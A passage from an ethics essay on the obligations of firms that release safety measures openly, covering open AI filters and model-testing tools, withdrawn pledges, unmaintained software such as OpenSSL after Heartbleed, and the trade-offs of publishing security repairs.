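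Even when a protective measure is open to anyone, only people with the staff and computers to run it can use it in practice. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, distinguish an open licence from real access, because the data, computing power and expertise that an AI system needs are often concentrated elsewhere. They report that no AI system had yet been recognised under the main certification standard for digital public goods. They treat openness as a matter of degree, and the Asian Development Bank warns in the foreword that demanding full openness of training data and of a model's inner workings could increase misuse.

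Petri benefits outsiders if somebody uses it to test a model and the model's developer acts on the result. Open release makes this more likely, since a university or a journalist can run tests that the developer would rather not run. gpt-oss-safeguard benefits outsiders more directly. A small website for teenagers that could never have built its own filter can use this one, making its users safer even if they have never heard of OpenAI.

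People who want to get past an open filter can practise on their own copy. A website can reduce this problem by keeping its policy private and combining the filter with human moderators. For most small sites, a filter that a determined person can evade is still much better than none.

### When a firm withdraws its pledge

Suppose the valve firm promises to keep its tool free, so a charity that was about to release its own tool gives up the project. Two years later the firm starts charging, and many plants stop using the tool. The charity needs three years to restart, and the households are unprotected during that time. If the firm had made no promise, they would have had the charity's tool.

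The firm has therefore made them worse off over that period, even though it had no duty to promise anything. It should keep the tool free for the three years it will take to build a replacement, or hand over its code and data so that the charity can build one sooner. If it can't afford either, it should at least give as much warning as possible, because a warning that comes only once the money has run out is probably too late.

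Carmakers would have had a similar complaint if Volvo had waited until they had all redesigned their cars around its seat belt and then demanded a royalty. A firm can rule this out from the start by granting a licence it can't revoke. A firm that sincerely intends to keep the measure open gives up little by doing this, and others can then rely on the measure without having to trust the firm's future owners.

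Anthropic's old promise to pause development, which it weakened in February 2026, is harder to assess. Outsiders couldn't have built their own protection in its place, but some people may have joined the company because of the promise, and legislators may have felt less need for a law. To the extent this happened, Anthropic owes more than an explanation, and it could fittingly make amends by supporting a law that does what the promise was meant to do.

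If withdrawing a pledge is wrong but never making one isn't, a cautious firm may decide to pledge nothing. A limited pledge would be better. If the firm promises to keep a tool free for five years, with two years' notice of any change after that, others know how far they can rely on it and the firm isn't bound forever.

### When nobody maintains a free measure

Software that nobody maintains becomes less safe as criminals find its flaws. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Until researchers discovered a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014, the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Several of those companies then paid into a fund to maintain such programs.

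The companies that used OpenSSL without contributing were more to blame than the people who gave it away. Still, a firm that releases a safety tool should tell users how long it will maintain the tool and who will take over afterwards. An abandoned tool can be worse than none if people trust it. For example, if a tool that checks valves can't recognise those made after 2026 but still displays a green light for them, a plant may cancel the inspections that would have found a fault.

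### When openness helps attackers more

Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a million machines have a flaw that few criminals know about, and each has a 1% chance of being attacked through it in the next month. We would expect 10,000 machines to be attacked. If the firm publishes a repair, the chance rises to 5% for any machine without it. If 60% of owners install the repair at once, about 20,000 of the other 400,000 machines will be attacked, twice as many as if the firm had said nothing. If 90% install it, only about 5,000 will be attacked.

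A firm that finds a security flaw in its software should release a repair, even though doing so shows attackers where to look, because criminals will probably find the flaw eventually and nobody would then have the repair. The firm should make the repair easy to install, preferably automatically, and wait a few weeks before publishing the technical details. Charging for the repair leaves more machines unprotected just when attackers have learned where to look, so a firm that sells its repairs may put the people who don't buy them in greater danger than before.
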